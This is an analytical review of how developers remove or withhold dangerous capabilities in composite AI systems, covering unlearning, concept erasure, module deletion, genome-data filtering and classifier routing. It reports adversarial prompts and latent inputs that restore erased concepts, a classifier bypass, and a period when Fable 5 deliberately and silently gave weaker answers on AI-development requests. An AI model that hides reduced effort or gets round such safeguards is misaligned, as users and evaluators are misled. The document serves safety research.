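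Under this procedure, a summary based on both a deleted record and a retained one can survive with the deleted fact still in it, although the paper's formal definition would remove it. Rewriting the summary from its remaining sources, as in *AfterDeleteBench*, would fix this. The blocklist also can't stop backflow by itself, because a regenerated fact gets a new identifier.

The parameter path therefore trains the model to be uncertain about the forgotten material. It minimises

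$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{CE}}^{D_R} + \lambda_F T^2\, \mathrm{KL}^{D_F}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta_0})$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss on the retain set $D_R$. The second measures how far the model's output probabilities on the forget set $D_F$, $p_\theta$, are from those of an untrained copy with random weights, $p_{\theta_0}$. The number $\lambda_F$ sets the strength of forgetting, and the temperature $T$ evens out both sets of probabilities. Gradient ascent can make a model confidently wrong, whereas the untrained copy doesn't give any answer an especially high probability.

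The experiments used II-Medical-8B, a medical language model, with a memory of 2,000 entries and three collections of medical questions. For one collection, MedQA, the system had to forget 100 questions.

| MedQA, 100 questions to forget | Accuracy on forgotten questions | Accuracy on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 89.3% | 91.0% |
| Memory path only | 85.7% | 88.3% |
| Parameter path only | 74.3% | 91.0% |
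| Both | 73.0% | 92.5% |

Nearly all of the drop came from training the weights. The 73% is also hard to interpret, because these are examination questions, and a model that had never seen them should answer them about as well as other unseen questions, roughly 90% of the time. The unlearned model does worse than that but still answers most of them. Its score on a membership attack improved from 0.637 to 0.552, where 0.5 is chance. For MedMCQA, another collection, the paper reports identical results for forgetting 100 and 1,000 questions, which suggests an error in one of the tables.

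The main results provide little evidence about backflow. In a test of the full loop, an agent stored question-answer pairs, deleted one, and could no longer retrieve it. The paper cites a single case study as evidence that cleaning only the weights or only the memory lets facts return. An experiment that counted how often agents write deleted facts back into memory would show how serious the problem is.

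### Locking the store

A developer may prefer to restrict access to a store instead of deleting from it. O'Brien and colleagues suggested in a footnote a database that only trusted users can draw on, but they did not test the idea.

The weights would have to lack the knowledge, because otherwise an untrusted user could get it without the database. Filtered models are a reasonable starting point, because O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted relearning through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat-related text. An ordinary model with a database attached would probably retain knowledge deleted from the database, just as the classifier still recognised its deleted images.

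The system would have to check each user's access before any text reaches the model's input. Giving every session the same documents and telling the model to withhold them from some users would repeat the approach that failed in 54 of Ramesh's 96 conversations. The agent's memory needs the same restrictions as the database, or its notes from a vaccine researcher's session could appear in a stranger's.

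The lock also achieves little if the system can find an equally good copy on the public web. It makes most sense for unpublished results, or for collections that took experts a long time to assemble. Such a collection can be worth protecting even when every document in it is public, because gathering and checking the documents is part of the work.

### Removable parts inside the model

A developer can also build something like a separate store into the weights. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve a small share of a model's weights for one subject before training starts. Text labelled as being on that subject changes only the reserved weights. For some of the other text, they switch the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. Unlabelled text can change any of the weights. After training, they set the reserved weights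 to zero.

Labelling mistakes do less harm with this method than with data filtering. A missed document mostly changes the reserved weights, which already handle similar text, whereas under filtering it would change weights throughout the model. Shilov and colleagues used the method to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Relearning it took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as after strict filtering, compared with 13 million after RMU. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%.

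*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several subjects, each with its own module. The operator switches on only the modules a given user may use, so one trained model can serve people with different permissions.

Both methods require training from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a finished mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. Its method, REX, adds eight experts to every layer, copied from existing experts that are used more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. The model is then trained further so that hazardous text changes only the new experts and ordinary text changes only the old ones, while the router learns to send each kind of text to the right group. Deleting the new experts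 gives a public model, while authorised users keep the full one. A light round of RMU removes some of the hazardous knowledge that remains in the public model.

On Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion parameters, the full version scored 80.8% on WMDP's biology questions and the public version scored 32.4%, where guessing scores 25%. The general knowledge score fell from 80.1% to 77.2%. The two versions differ only in the added experts, so those experts account for the whole difference in scores. On another model, Intern-S2, deleting the experts lowered the biology score only from 79.4% to 64.3%. Most of the drop came from the RMU step, which brought the score down to 29.6%.

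Jin and colleagues also report that the removal persists after further training. After 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, the public Qwen3.5 model scored 42.8%, while one unlearned with RMU alone rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. But they trained the REX model with its added experts still attached, so those experts could absorb anything hazardous, and deleted them afterwards. This is a fair test for a developer who keeps improving a model before release. An outsider who trains the public version might recover more of the knowledge, because that version no longer has the added experts.

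These are also closed-book scores, so they don't show whether the public model could use a hazardous document that a search tool found. The RMU step might prevent the model from using it, as it did in Peng and colleagues' experiments.

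## Does removal in an encoder or decoder carry through the pipeline?

Missing knowledge can re-enter a system in images as well as documents. Systems that read or produce images have separate components for text and images, and editing one component affects only the inputs that pass through it. A developer therefore has to know which components process each kind of input.

### How a prompt becomes a picture

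*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the three main components of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. A text encoder turns the user's prompt into vectors (lists of numbers). A denoiser uses these vectors to build a latent, a compressed version of the picture. A decoder then turns the latent into pixels.

The denoiser starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step. As *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) explains, the prompt guides these steps through cross-attention layers. In such a layer, each location in the latent has a vector called a query, and each token of the prompt has two vectors, a key and a value. The layer compares queries with keys to compute the weights

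$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where the rows of $Q$ are the queries, the rows of $K$ are the keys, and $d$ is the length of each vector. Softmax makes the weights for each location positive and makes them add up to 1. Each location then receives the weighted sum of the values, $AV$. If the prompt is "an airplane over a lake", a location near the top of the picture might give most of its weight to "airplane".

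Suppose a developer wants this system to stop drawing airplanes. After an edit to the text encoder, the word "airplane" no longer produces vectors that lead to an airplane, but the denoiser can still draw one. A user can get an airplane without the word by uploading a photograph of one for editing. *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) describes another way, which is to use an image adapter, an added component that lets a picture guide the denoiser.

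An edit to the cross-attention layers cuts the link between the word's vectors and the picture, but the rest of the denoiser may still be able to complete an airplane that enters in some other way. A more thorough edit to the denoiser would block more of these routes, but it could also damage pictures of birds or kites.

### Editing only the text encoder

*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) presents HiRM, a method that changes only the text encoder. HiRM adapts RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a language model's activations in a meaningless direction.

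Earlier research had traced visual attributes such as artistic style to the first block of the encoder, CLIP. Lee and colleagues first tried pushing that block's output towards random directions. This suppressed nudity, their target, but it also ruined other pictures. A score for how well pictures match their prompts fell from 0.310 to 0.187. They think this happened because the block handles basic features that many concepts share.

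HiRM therefore changes the weights of the first block but sets its training target at the last block, where the features have combined into a complete concept. For each prompt that contains the unwanted concept, it minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|h_t - c\,\hat{r}_t\right\|^2$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $h_t$ is the last block's output for token $t$, $\hat{r}_t$ is a random direction, and $c$ sets how far to push. A second version replaces the random direction with the encoder's output for a more general concept, so that "Van Gogh" has roughly the effect of "painting".

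With the second version, a classifier failed to find the erased style in 96.2% of the pictures whose prompts asked for it, and the figure was the same for erased objects. The classifier still recognised 92.7% of the other styles and 97.8% of the other objects. On prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, the share of pictures with nudity fell from 17.8% to 0.7%. Prompts optimised against the edited model still produced nudity 19.0% of the time, compared with 78.2% for the original model.

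Because HiRM doesn't change the denoiser, a developer can move the edited encoder to another image generator that uses CLIP. Lee and colleagues put it into Flux, a newer system with a different kind of denoiser, without further training. They also combined it with three methods that edit the denoiser. The table shows how often one set of adversarial prompts produced nudity in Flux with the random-direction version of HiRM.

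| Edit to Flux's denoiser | Original text encoder | Edited text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 37.9% |
| ESD | 41.1% | 12.6% |
| EraseAnything | 29.5% | 3.2% |
| CA | 11.6% | 3.2% |

The edited encoder more than halved the rate in Flux, but in Stable Diffusion the same version of HiRM had lowered it from 95.8% to zero on these prompts. The effect was probably weaker in Flux because Flux also sends the prompt through a second text encoder, T5, which HiRM doesn't change. If so, the two encoders partly substitute for each other, and a cut set for this route would have to include both. Editing T5 as well would test this explanation.

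Editing the denoiser too helped more than it would have if the two edits worked independently. EraseAnything alone left a third of the nude pictures, and HiRM alone left 43%. Independent edits would together have left about 14%, reducing the share of all pictures that were nude from 88.4% to 12.6%, but the measured share was 3.2%. Pictures matched ordinary prompts as well as before.

Combining edits can still weaken abilities the system should keep. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues joined an encoder edited to suppress nudity with a denoiser edited to forget 50 celebrities. The system's accuracy on the celebrities it should still draw was 79.3%, compared with 88.5% when only the denoiser had been edited.

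In one test, the original model began each picture and the edited model finished it, which comes close to supplying the concept as an image. A classifier recognised the erased concept in 9.4% of the results with HiRM and 42.7% with UCE, which edits the denoiser's cross-attention layers. HiRM leaves the denoiser intact, so its low figure is surprising. The edited encoder still supplied the prompt's vectors for the remaining steps, which may have steered the unfinished picture towards something else. A picture that was nearly complete when the edited model took over would probably be harder to redirect.

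### Inputs other than ordinary prompts

Most erasure tests use written prompts. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) also tested two other kinds of input on Stable Diffusion 1.4 after applying three methods that edit the denoiser. The targets were ten everyday categories, such as airplanes, and an object detector checked each picture for the erased category.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts |
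|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 96.1% | 95.0% |
| ESD | 26.5% | 66.7% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 36.9% |
| Receler | 15.0% | 14.8% |

Receler, the only one that includes adversarial training, did equally well on both kinds of prompt. According to *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), a prompt with a related meaning but different words can bring back an erased concept even if it wasn't deliberately optimised to do so. The paper's method uses reference pictures as well as text during erasure to cover more of what the concept looks like.

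The second kind of input in M-ErasureBench was a learned embedding, a vector that a program fits to a reference picture so that it works like a new word for what the picture shows. The third was an inverted latent, produced by running the denoising process backwards on an existing picture. People use both in ordinary work to personalise an image generator or edit a photograph.

The three methods were much less reliable on these inputs. When the experimenters had full access to the erased model and used inverted latents with an empty prompt, the erased concept appeared in more than 90% of pictures from the models without adversarial training. Weng and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly disrupt the link between words and pictures.

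The 90% figure needs careful interpretation because an inverted latent already carries information about the original picture. A system that receives an airplane and returns it has reproduced a picture the user already had. Learned embeddings better test whether the denoiser can still draw the concept, because generation starts from fresh noise.

Weng and colleagues also propose a defence that runs during image generation. It finds the part of the latent that corresponds to the erased concept and replaces it with noise, which lowered the rate by up to 40% in the hardest setting. However, the defence uses the original, unerased model to find that part, so the concept remains elsewhere in the system, as it does with the Spiderman filter.

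### The decoder

Researchers have concentrated on the text encoder and the denoiser, and direct evidence about erasing a concept in the decoder is lacking. The decoder looks like a promising place to do it because every generated picture passes through it, whether the user began with a prompt or a photograph.

But the decoder doesn't receive the prompt. It reconstructs any picture from its latent, so an edit would have to make it fail on latents of airplanes and still work on all others. The airplane would also remain in the latent, and anyone who reconnected an original decoder could see it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* makes a similar argument about the last stage of a language model. A decoder edit might be enough for a company that runs the whole system on its own servers, but it would offer little protection in a published model whose parts users can replace.

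### From text to pictures and back

A vision-language model takes in pictures as well as text and answers in text. Its vision encoder turns a picture into vectors, its fusion layers convert the vectors into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. A written question can go straight to the language model.

In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether unlearning with one kind of input carries over to the other. They used three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with different fusion layers. They applied gradient ascent on harmful answers, trained the models to give a fixed refusal, and penalised changes in behaviour on harmless inputs. The training therefore acted on the models' willingness to answer as well as their knowledge.

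After unlearning with text alone, LLaVA gave harmful answers to 0.4% of 500 test images, and the other two models also stayed below 0.5%. Unlearning with images carried over less well. The table shows how many of 72 harmful text requests still succeeded, according to an automatic safety classifier.

| Model | How picture information reaches the language model | Before image unlearning | After image unlearning |
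|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | As extra tokens next to the text | 36.1% | 13.9% |
| InstructBLIP | Compressed into 32 tokens | 15.3% | 2.8% |
| IDEFICS | Through layers spread across the language model | 31.9% | 9.7% |

For LLaVA, 10 of the 26 requests that had succeeded before still succeeded. Balaji and colleagues suggest that LLaVA's loose connection allows the language model to treat pictures and text separately, so it can learn to refuse one and still answer the other. InstructBLIP's narrow connection seems to tie the two more closely. However, the InstructBLIP result is based on a fall from 11 successful requests to 2, so the ranking of the three designs is uncertain.

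The real rates are probably higher. In a sample checked by three people, the classifier missed about half of the answers they judged unsafe, and 74% of the unsafe answers given after unlearning. A cruder count of replies without a refusal phrase gives 40.3% for LLaVA, but this includes garbled replies that are of no use. Much of the suppressed behaviour also returned under harder tests.

### Where to edit a vision-language model

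Balaji and colleagues then repeated the image unlearning, comparing edits to only the vision encoder, the fusion layers, the language model, or the fusion layers and language model together.

| Edited part | Effect on harmful text requests | Effect on harmful images |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | None in any model | Weaker than editing the language model |
| Fusion layers | None in any model | Weaker than editing the language model |
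| Language model | Fewer succeeded | Strongest of the three single edits |
| Fusion layers and language model | No consistent gain over the language model alone | No consistent gain over the language model alone |

In IDEFICS, the unlearning carried over less after editing both the language model and the fusion layers than after editing the language model alone. In InstructBLIP, editing the fusion layers as well made no difference.

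Balaji and colleagues infer that the harmful behaviour is in the language model, and that developers don't need to edit the other parts. The comparison on text requests can't establish this, because in LLaVA a request without a picture never passes through the vision encoder or the layer that connects it to the language model. Editing those parts couldn't change the answer, wherever the knowledge is. The results on images are better evidence, because those inputs pass through all three parts and editing the language model still worked best.

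Choosing which of the language model's weights to change also helped. Balaji and colleagues' own method, CrossInf, estimates which small groups of weights most strongly connect the images in the forget set with the model's behaviour on text, and restricts the unlearning to those groups. In LLaVA, the share of text requests that succeeded fell from 13.9% to 1.4%, and in the other two models it fell to zero. The developer needs a few harmful text requests to choose the weights, but doesn't train on them.

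### Facts about people and places

The result was the opposite for real-world facts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, built a benchmark called UNLINK-VL around 250 people, landmarks, films and other subjects. They kept only subjects that the models could recognise both by name and in a picture. Each question has two versions. For example, one asks where Taylor Swift was born, and the other shows her picture and asks where the person in it was born.

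They trained models to forget the facts using either text alone or text with pictures, and tested them with different pictures. The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the forget set when training could change all the weights. Lower accuracy means more forgetting.

| Method | Text unlearning, asked by name | Text unlearning, asked with a picture | Picture unlearning, asked with a picture | Picture unlearning, asked by name |
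|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 82.6% | 82.6% | 85.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1% | 74.2% | 52.4% | 66.8% |
| DPO | 58.9% | 75.8% | 56.0% | 68.4% |
| Refusal training | 52.9% | 72.6% | 48.8% | 64.3% |
| NPO | 49.8% | 71.0% | 45.2% | 62.9% |

After text unlearning with NPO, the model lost 41% of its original accuracy on questions that named the subject, but only 14% on questions that showed a picture. When a question asked where Taylor Swift was born, the model replied that it didn't know the exact location, but when the question showed her picture instead of her name, it correctly answered West Reading.

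Liu and colleagues call the difference between two such losses the transfer penalty, which is 27 percentage points here. The penalty averaged 21.2 points from text to pictures and 12.2 points from pictures to text across all the methods and both ways of training they tried. A model four times as large showed the same imbalance.

None of the methods came close to complete forgetting, even when the test matched the training. After picture unlearning with NPO, the model still answered 45.2% of the picture questions. It also answered 50.7% of the picture questions that required two linked facts, down from 66.9%.

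The two studies may disagree partly because of their test images. The images in Balaji and colleagues' text-to-image test showed written requests, so the model was still responding to words. In UNLINK-VL, a picture replaces the name, so the model has to recognise the subject before it can recall the fact. Unlearning that weakens the link from a name to a birthplace may leave the link from a face to that birthplace almost intact. Refusing harmful requests is also a more general behaviour than forgetting one person's birthplace, so it may carry over more easily.

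How the model first learned the material could matter too. Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, taught Gemma-3-4b to name 100 invented people, either from written descriptions or from pictures. They then trained it on different names to make it unlearn the original ones. When they used the same kind of input for learning and unlearning, accuracy fell by similar amounts on descriptions and pictures. But when a model had learned from pictures and unlearned from descriptions, its accuracy fell mainly on descriptions.

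This fits Balaji and colleagues' results if the language models had learned the harmful material from text. It fits UNLINK-VL less well, because the models presumably learned most birthplaces from text, but text unlearning carried over poorly. The models may also have learned some of these facts from captioned pictures. Wen and colleagues controlled their model's training data, which nobody can do for facts a model has already learned.

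### Putting an edited language model back

A developer could also apply unlearning to the language model alone, then reconnect it to the original vision components. In *Stochastic Meta-Unlearning*, Liu, Duan and colleagues (2026) tried this with two vision-language models they had trained to classify memes, for example as hateful or not hateful. After unlearning on the memes' text, the language model classified the memes chosen for unlearning less accurately from their text alone. But the complete system, which also saw the pictures, often classified them correctly again. The paper calls this a component-system mismatch.

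Their remedy, Stochastic Meta-Unlearning (SMU), prepares the language model in advance. Each round applies a few steps of text unlearning, puts the result back into the complete system, and measures forgetting and retained ability with images included. SMU then adjusts the starting weights so that the same steps work better next time. The vision components never change. When a real request arrives, the developer needs only text for the unlearning.

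With Qwen2.5-VL on the hateful memes, SMU left the complete system 20.8% accurate on the forget set and 72.3% accurate on the retain set. NPO applied through the complete system left it 64.2% accurate on the forget set and 52.1% accurate on the retain set. Gradient difference lowered accuracy on the forget set to 0.9%, but it also lowered accuracy on the retain set to 31.2%.

As with the medical questions in *Agentic Unlearning*, a low forget score here doesn't show that the system has lost the knowledge. A model trained on all of the memes classified 80.8% of new ones correctly, and guessing between the two possible answers would score around 50%. The system scored 20.8%, so it was usually giving the wrong label or no usable label. The experiment does show that feedback from the complete system can make a trained change in behaviour hold when pictures are present.

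Liu and colleagues also report that editing the image side is unreliable. Their evidence is doubtful, because all 18 scores for image-side edits on the hateful memes are identical to those for Qwen edited through the complete system. The same results may have ended up in both tables by mistake. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the vision components unchanged could limit forgetting if those components hold most of the target information.

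Removing a capability from one component affects the whole system most when every route to the capability passes through the edited part, which can be much smaller than the component. A vision-language model's language model produces every answer, but text unlearning in UNLINK-VL mostly affected questions that used a name. An image generator's denoiser produces every picture, but if an edit only breaks the link between certain words and a concept, the generator can still produce the concept by other routes. Developers therefore have to test the system with every kind of input it accepts, even after finding the right component to edit.

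## Can another model supply or withhold the missing capability?

Besides encoders and decoders, a composite system can include a second model, which may do what the first can't. Biologists, for example, pair a general language model with specialist models trained on DNA or protein data. The language model interprets a request in ordinary words, picks a specialist, prepares its input and reads the results. The specialist does the technical step in between. If it doesn't rely on the language model's knowledge of that step, removing that knowledge changes little about what the system can do.

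A second model can also be used to withhold a capability that the system still contains. A developer can leave a strong model unchanged and have the system send certain requests to a weaker one.

### What specialist models do

A genome model learns from DNA much as a language model learns from text. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains that the genome model Evo 2 trains by predicting the next nucleotide, one of the four chemical letters of DNA. After training, it can continue a sequence. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* reports an "autocomplete" test in which experimenters gave earlier versions of Evo part of a common bacterial gene and had them write the rest. A genome model can also estimate whether a mutation does damage. Evolution tends to weed out damaging changes, so the model gives them a low probability.

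Protein models do narrower jobs. AlphaFold3 predicts the shape a protein folds into. ProteinMPNN starts from a shape and proposes sequences likely to fold into it. ESM-2 estimates how plausible a protein sequence is.

None of these models can take a goal in plain English and work out the steps. Someone has to choose the right file, set the options and judge the output. For a task that needs this technical step, the specialist and its operator are both necessary, unless something else in the system can do the work of one of them.

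### Leaving sequences out of training

*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) presents a model trained on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA. Its developers left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. NVIDIA, which helped develop the model, lists a wider exclusion for both Evo and Evo 2, covering the viruses of all eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. This is data filtering, as in the Deep Ignorance models, but the sorting is easier because a virus's genome usually comes with a species label, whereas hazardous ideas can turn up in any kind of text.

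A standard way to check such an exclusion is to measure the model's perplexity on the missing sequences:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $N$ is the length of the sequence and $p$ is the probability the model assigned to each letter $x_i$ given the letters before it. A model that was always certain and right would score 1, while one that gave all four letters equal probability would score 4. If the exclusion worked, the score should be close to 4 on the excluded viruses and lower on other sequences.

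*The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that the exclusion weakened both Evo 2's modelling of human viruses and its predictions about them. According to BioNews, Evo 2 produced only random DNA when prompted to write human virus sequences. Both results are for the model as released, but its weights are public, so the exclusion also has to remain effective after other people train the model further.

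Later evaluations found that the effect of filtering only partly survives further training. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* reports that retraining restored some of the excluded capability, even for viruses not included in the retraining data. On a separate prediction task, the retrained model scored 0.6, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, from Princeton's technology policy centre, concludes more pessimistically that filtered knowledge is easy to restore. Better predictions are still far from a design that works in a laboratory. But O'Brien and colleagues' language models resisted relearning, and the contrast suggests that developers can't assume filtering will last equally well in every kind of model. Genome models may relearn faster because all genomes share so much structure, but the two groups' tests were too different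 for a close comparison.

### Agents that operate specialist models

Excluding a capability from the specialist also limits what the pair can do, as long as the language model can't do the same step and the system has no other specialist. How much the language model contributes depends on how well it can operate the specialist.

Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* with a protein design project that has both beneficial and harmful uses. They did not publish the hazardous details. Each agent first wrote a plan for the whole project, then did eight separate tasks, such as finding a protein's structure, selecting a design tool, running ProteinMPNN and choosing the best designs from AlphaFold3's results. Each task came with the correct answers to any earlier tasks it depended on, so one mistake didn't ruin the rest. The agents attempted every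 task ten times, and partly correct answers earned partial credit.

Eleven researchers with relevant expertise did three of the tasks without AI assistants, in one to four hours each.

| Operator | Writing the plan | Running ProteinMPNN | Choosing designs from AlphaFold3's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
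| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Human experts | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

GPT-OSS 120B wrote the best plans but could hardly use the tools. DeepSeek V3.2 often stopped before finishing the task. When Cai and colleagues left out those runs, its score for running ProteinMPNN rose to 0.97. These models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

Even the best agents were unreliable over the whole project. Cai and colleagues suggest estimating the chance of completing it by multiplying the rates of perfect scores on the eight tasks. For Gemini 3 Pro that gives

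$$1 \times 1 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 1 \times 0.5 \times 1 \times 0.6 = 0.027$$

or about 3%. The two factors of 0.3 come from tasks that depend on knowing the biology of the protein. In one of them, the agent has to identify the parts of the protein that a redesign must leave alone. GPT-OSS 120B scored 0.89 on it, well ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 0.55 and Claude Sonnet 4 at 0.48, and did so with little or no tool use. Cai and colleagues think it was reciting from its training data. All the agents had web search for this task, so search was a poor substitute for remembering the answer. Removing that knowledge from a language model might therefore weaken the pair at this step, even with the specialist tools intact.

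Seven of the 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, refused every task. One model's refusals protect only the systems that depend on it. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that models judged safe individually enabled misuse more often when combined than when used alone. Spera's theorem describes this kind of gap.

### Is the pair better than either model alone?

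ABLE can't show whether another model could supply or withhold the missing capability, because it compares different operators of the same tools. Every agent had access to ProteinMPNN, and ProteinMPNN can't attempt the project by itself.

*Speak to a Protein* (2025) offers a weaker comparison. It describes a protein-research agent that runs on GPT-5.4 and combines data from several sources. The agent scored 78.5% on BixBench-Verified-50, a set of bioinformatics questions. Two general coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Agents SDK with GPT-5.2, scored 65.3% and 61.3%. Specialised tools may explain the lead, but so may the language model, since all three agents used different ones. Biomni Lab, whose developers had tuned its tools and documents to this type of work, scored highest at 88.7%.

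Anthropic gave protein design tools to its model Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026. Without human help, the model chose where on the target a new protein should attach, ran the tools and recovered from failures. Here too, the comparison was with skilled people using the tools, and the model matched or beat them. Nine of the 14 targets yielded strong candidates for drug design.

A test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 comes closest to separating the parts. The models had to estimate how likely each of 1,000 unpublished variants of a virus's outer shell was to assemble properly. The virus is harmless and used as a carrier in gene therapy. The models worked either with only their own reasoning and ordinary programming tools, or with ESM-2 as well. Anthropic compared both conditions with a simple use of ESM-2 alone, and scored each by how often it would rank a variant that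 assembles above one that doesn't.

Every Claude model from Sonnet 4.6 onwards beat ESM-2 alone, including when it relied on reasoning. Anthropic plots the scores but doesn't state in its text whether Mythos 5 did better with ESM-2 than without it, so the value of pairing them remains unclear. The result does show that ESM-2 wasn't necessary for this task, so leaving sequences out of its training would have removed only one of two substitutes. However, according to Anthropic, assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, and specialist models may matter more for harder ones.

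In further conditions, Anthropic supplied public protein sequences for the models to train their own specialist on. Some came from a different variety of the virus and were potentially misleading. Several older Claude models then did worse than they had by reasoning alone, while Mythos 5 stayed about as accurate as before. An extra component can make a system less capable if the model in charge relies on its output when it shouldn't.

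### Agents that build the specialist

A language model that can program may be able to build the specialist model itself. In another test with unpublished data, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 measurements of some RNA sequences without telling it what they measured. The model had to build its own predictor and then design new sequences that would score highly. Its average prediction score was higher than that of 90% of the 57 people who had taken the same test, all among the top US workers in the field. One of its eight attempts also beat the best human design.

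*ReproBAIT* (2026) asked coding agents to rebuild published biology models, in one condition using only the paper. It measures fidelity as the rebuilt tool's score divided by the original's. On a model that designs molecules within set restrictions, all four agents had average fidelity between 99.2% and 101.6%, although this task leaves little room to do better or worse. The strongest agents also matched or exceeded ProteinMPNN at its main task. One agent returned a lookup table of known structures when it should have trained a model. A test limited to structures in the table would not have revealed the difference.

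Withholding a specialist model's weights offers less protection when its method and training data are public. If an agent can reproduce the method, the data are harder to replace, so an exclusion works better when it relies on scarce data than when it relies on sequences anyone can download.

### Sending requests to a weaker model

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 together with Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two have the same weights, but Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check requests and answers for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When one detects such a topic in Anthropic's apps, a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the app tells the user. The API blocks the request by default, but developers can turn on the same fallback. According to Anthropic's help page, a few kinds of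 request get no fallback. In early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

This is routing. It changes which component does the work and leaves the knowledge and skill of every component in place. Suppose the strong model succeeds at a hazardous task with probability $c_{\text{strong}}$, the weak one with probability $c_{\text{weak}}$, and the classifier catches a share $r$ of the requests, regardless of how hard they are. The system then succeeds with probability

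$$C = r\,c_{\text{weak}} + (1-r)\,c_{\text{strong}}$$

In a made-up example, the strong model succeeds 80% of the time, the weak model succeeds 30% of the time, and the classifier routes 95% of the relevant requests to the weak model. The system then succeeds 32.5% of the time. A perfect classifier would lower this only to 30%, because routing can't withhold capabilities the weak model also has. Fable 5's cybersecurity results fit this pattern. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 with the fallback on. When the system blocked the requests instead, Fable 5 made no progress on the tests.

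The amount withheld also changes whenever the fallback model does. By August 2026, Fable 5's biology requests went to the newer Opus 5.

When a system with specialist tools switches to a weaker model, that model may still be able to operate many of the tools. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, already ran ProteinMPNN as well as the human experts in ABLE. But the Opus models that Cai and colleagues tested refused every task, so a weaker model's own refusals and filters can block steps it is able to perform. Routing adds the most protection where only the strongest model is capable enough for the task.

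### Recognising the request

Routing works only if the classifier correctly identifies a request's purpose, which can be hard even for an expert because research towards a medicine can look much like research towards a poison. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by studying toxic components of snake venom.

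Anthropic therefore set the classifiers to catch many requests that were probably harmless, and at launch they redirected almost all requests about biology. Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier. The August update cut biology-related switches by about 85%. Fable 5 could then help with lab results, symptoms and school biology, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. A developer who uses unlearning to remove a topic has to draw a similar line between the forget set and the retain set, and must change the model again to move it. With routing, Anthropic could move the line without changing Fable 5's weights, and it can give vetted researchers more access to the same model.

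Classifiers also miss requests they are meant to catch. An external bug bounty found no universal bypass in more than 1,000 hours of testing, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Amazon researchers then reported a narrower bypass that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models on 12 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also redirects a larger number of harmless programming requests. It also reports that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities. Successfully switching those requests to Opus 4.8 would therefore have withheld only what Opus 4.8's own safeguards blocked.

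Anthropic at first had Fable 5 answer requests about building advanced AI models itself, but with deliberately reduced effectiveness and without telling the user (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that people should know when a tool's answers are being weakened, and by 11 June Anthropic had replaced the hidden safeguard with a switch to an Opus model. Hidden weakening would also mislead anyone measuring the system, because it would look like a missing capability.

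### If the weights leak

Routing restricts only people who use the model through the company's service. Someone who steals Fable 5's weights gets Mythos 5 without a classifier. Anthropic acknowledges that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unprotected biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. Routing can't restrict the use of Evo 2 because its weights are published, so anyone can run them without the developers' classifiers.

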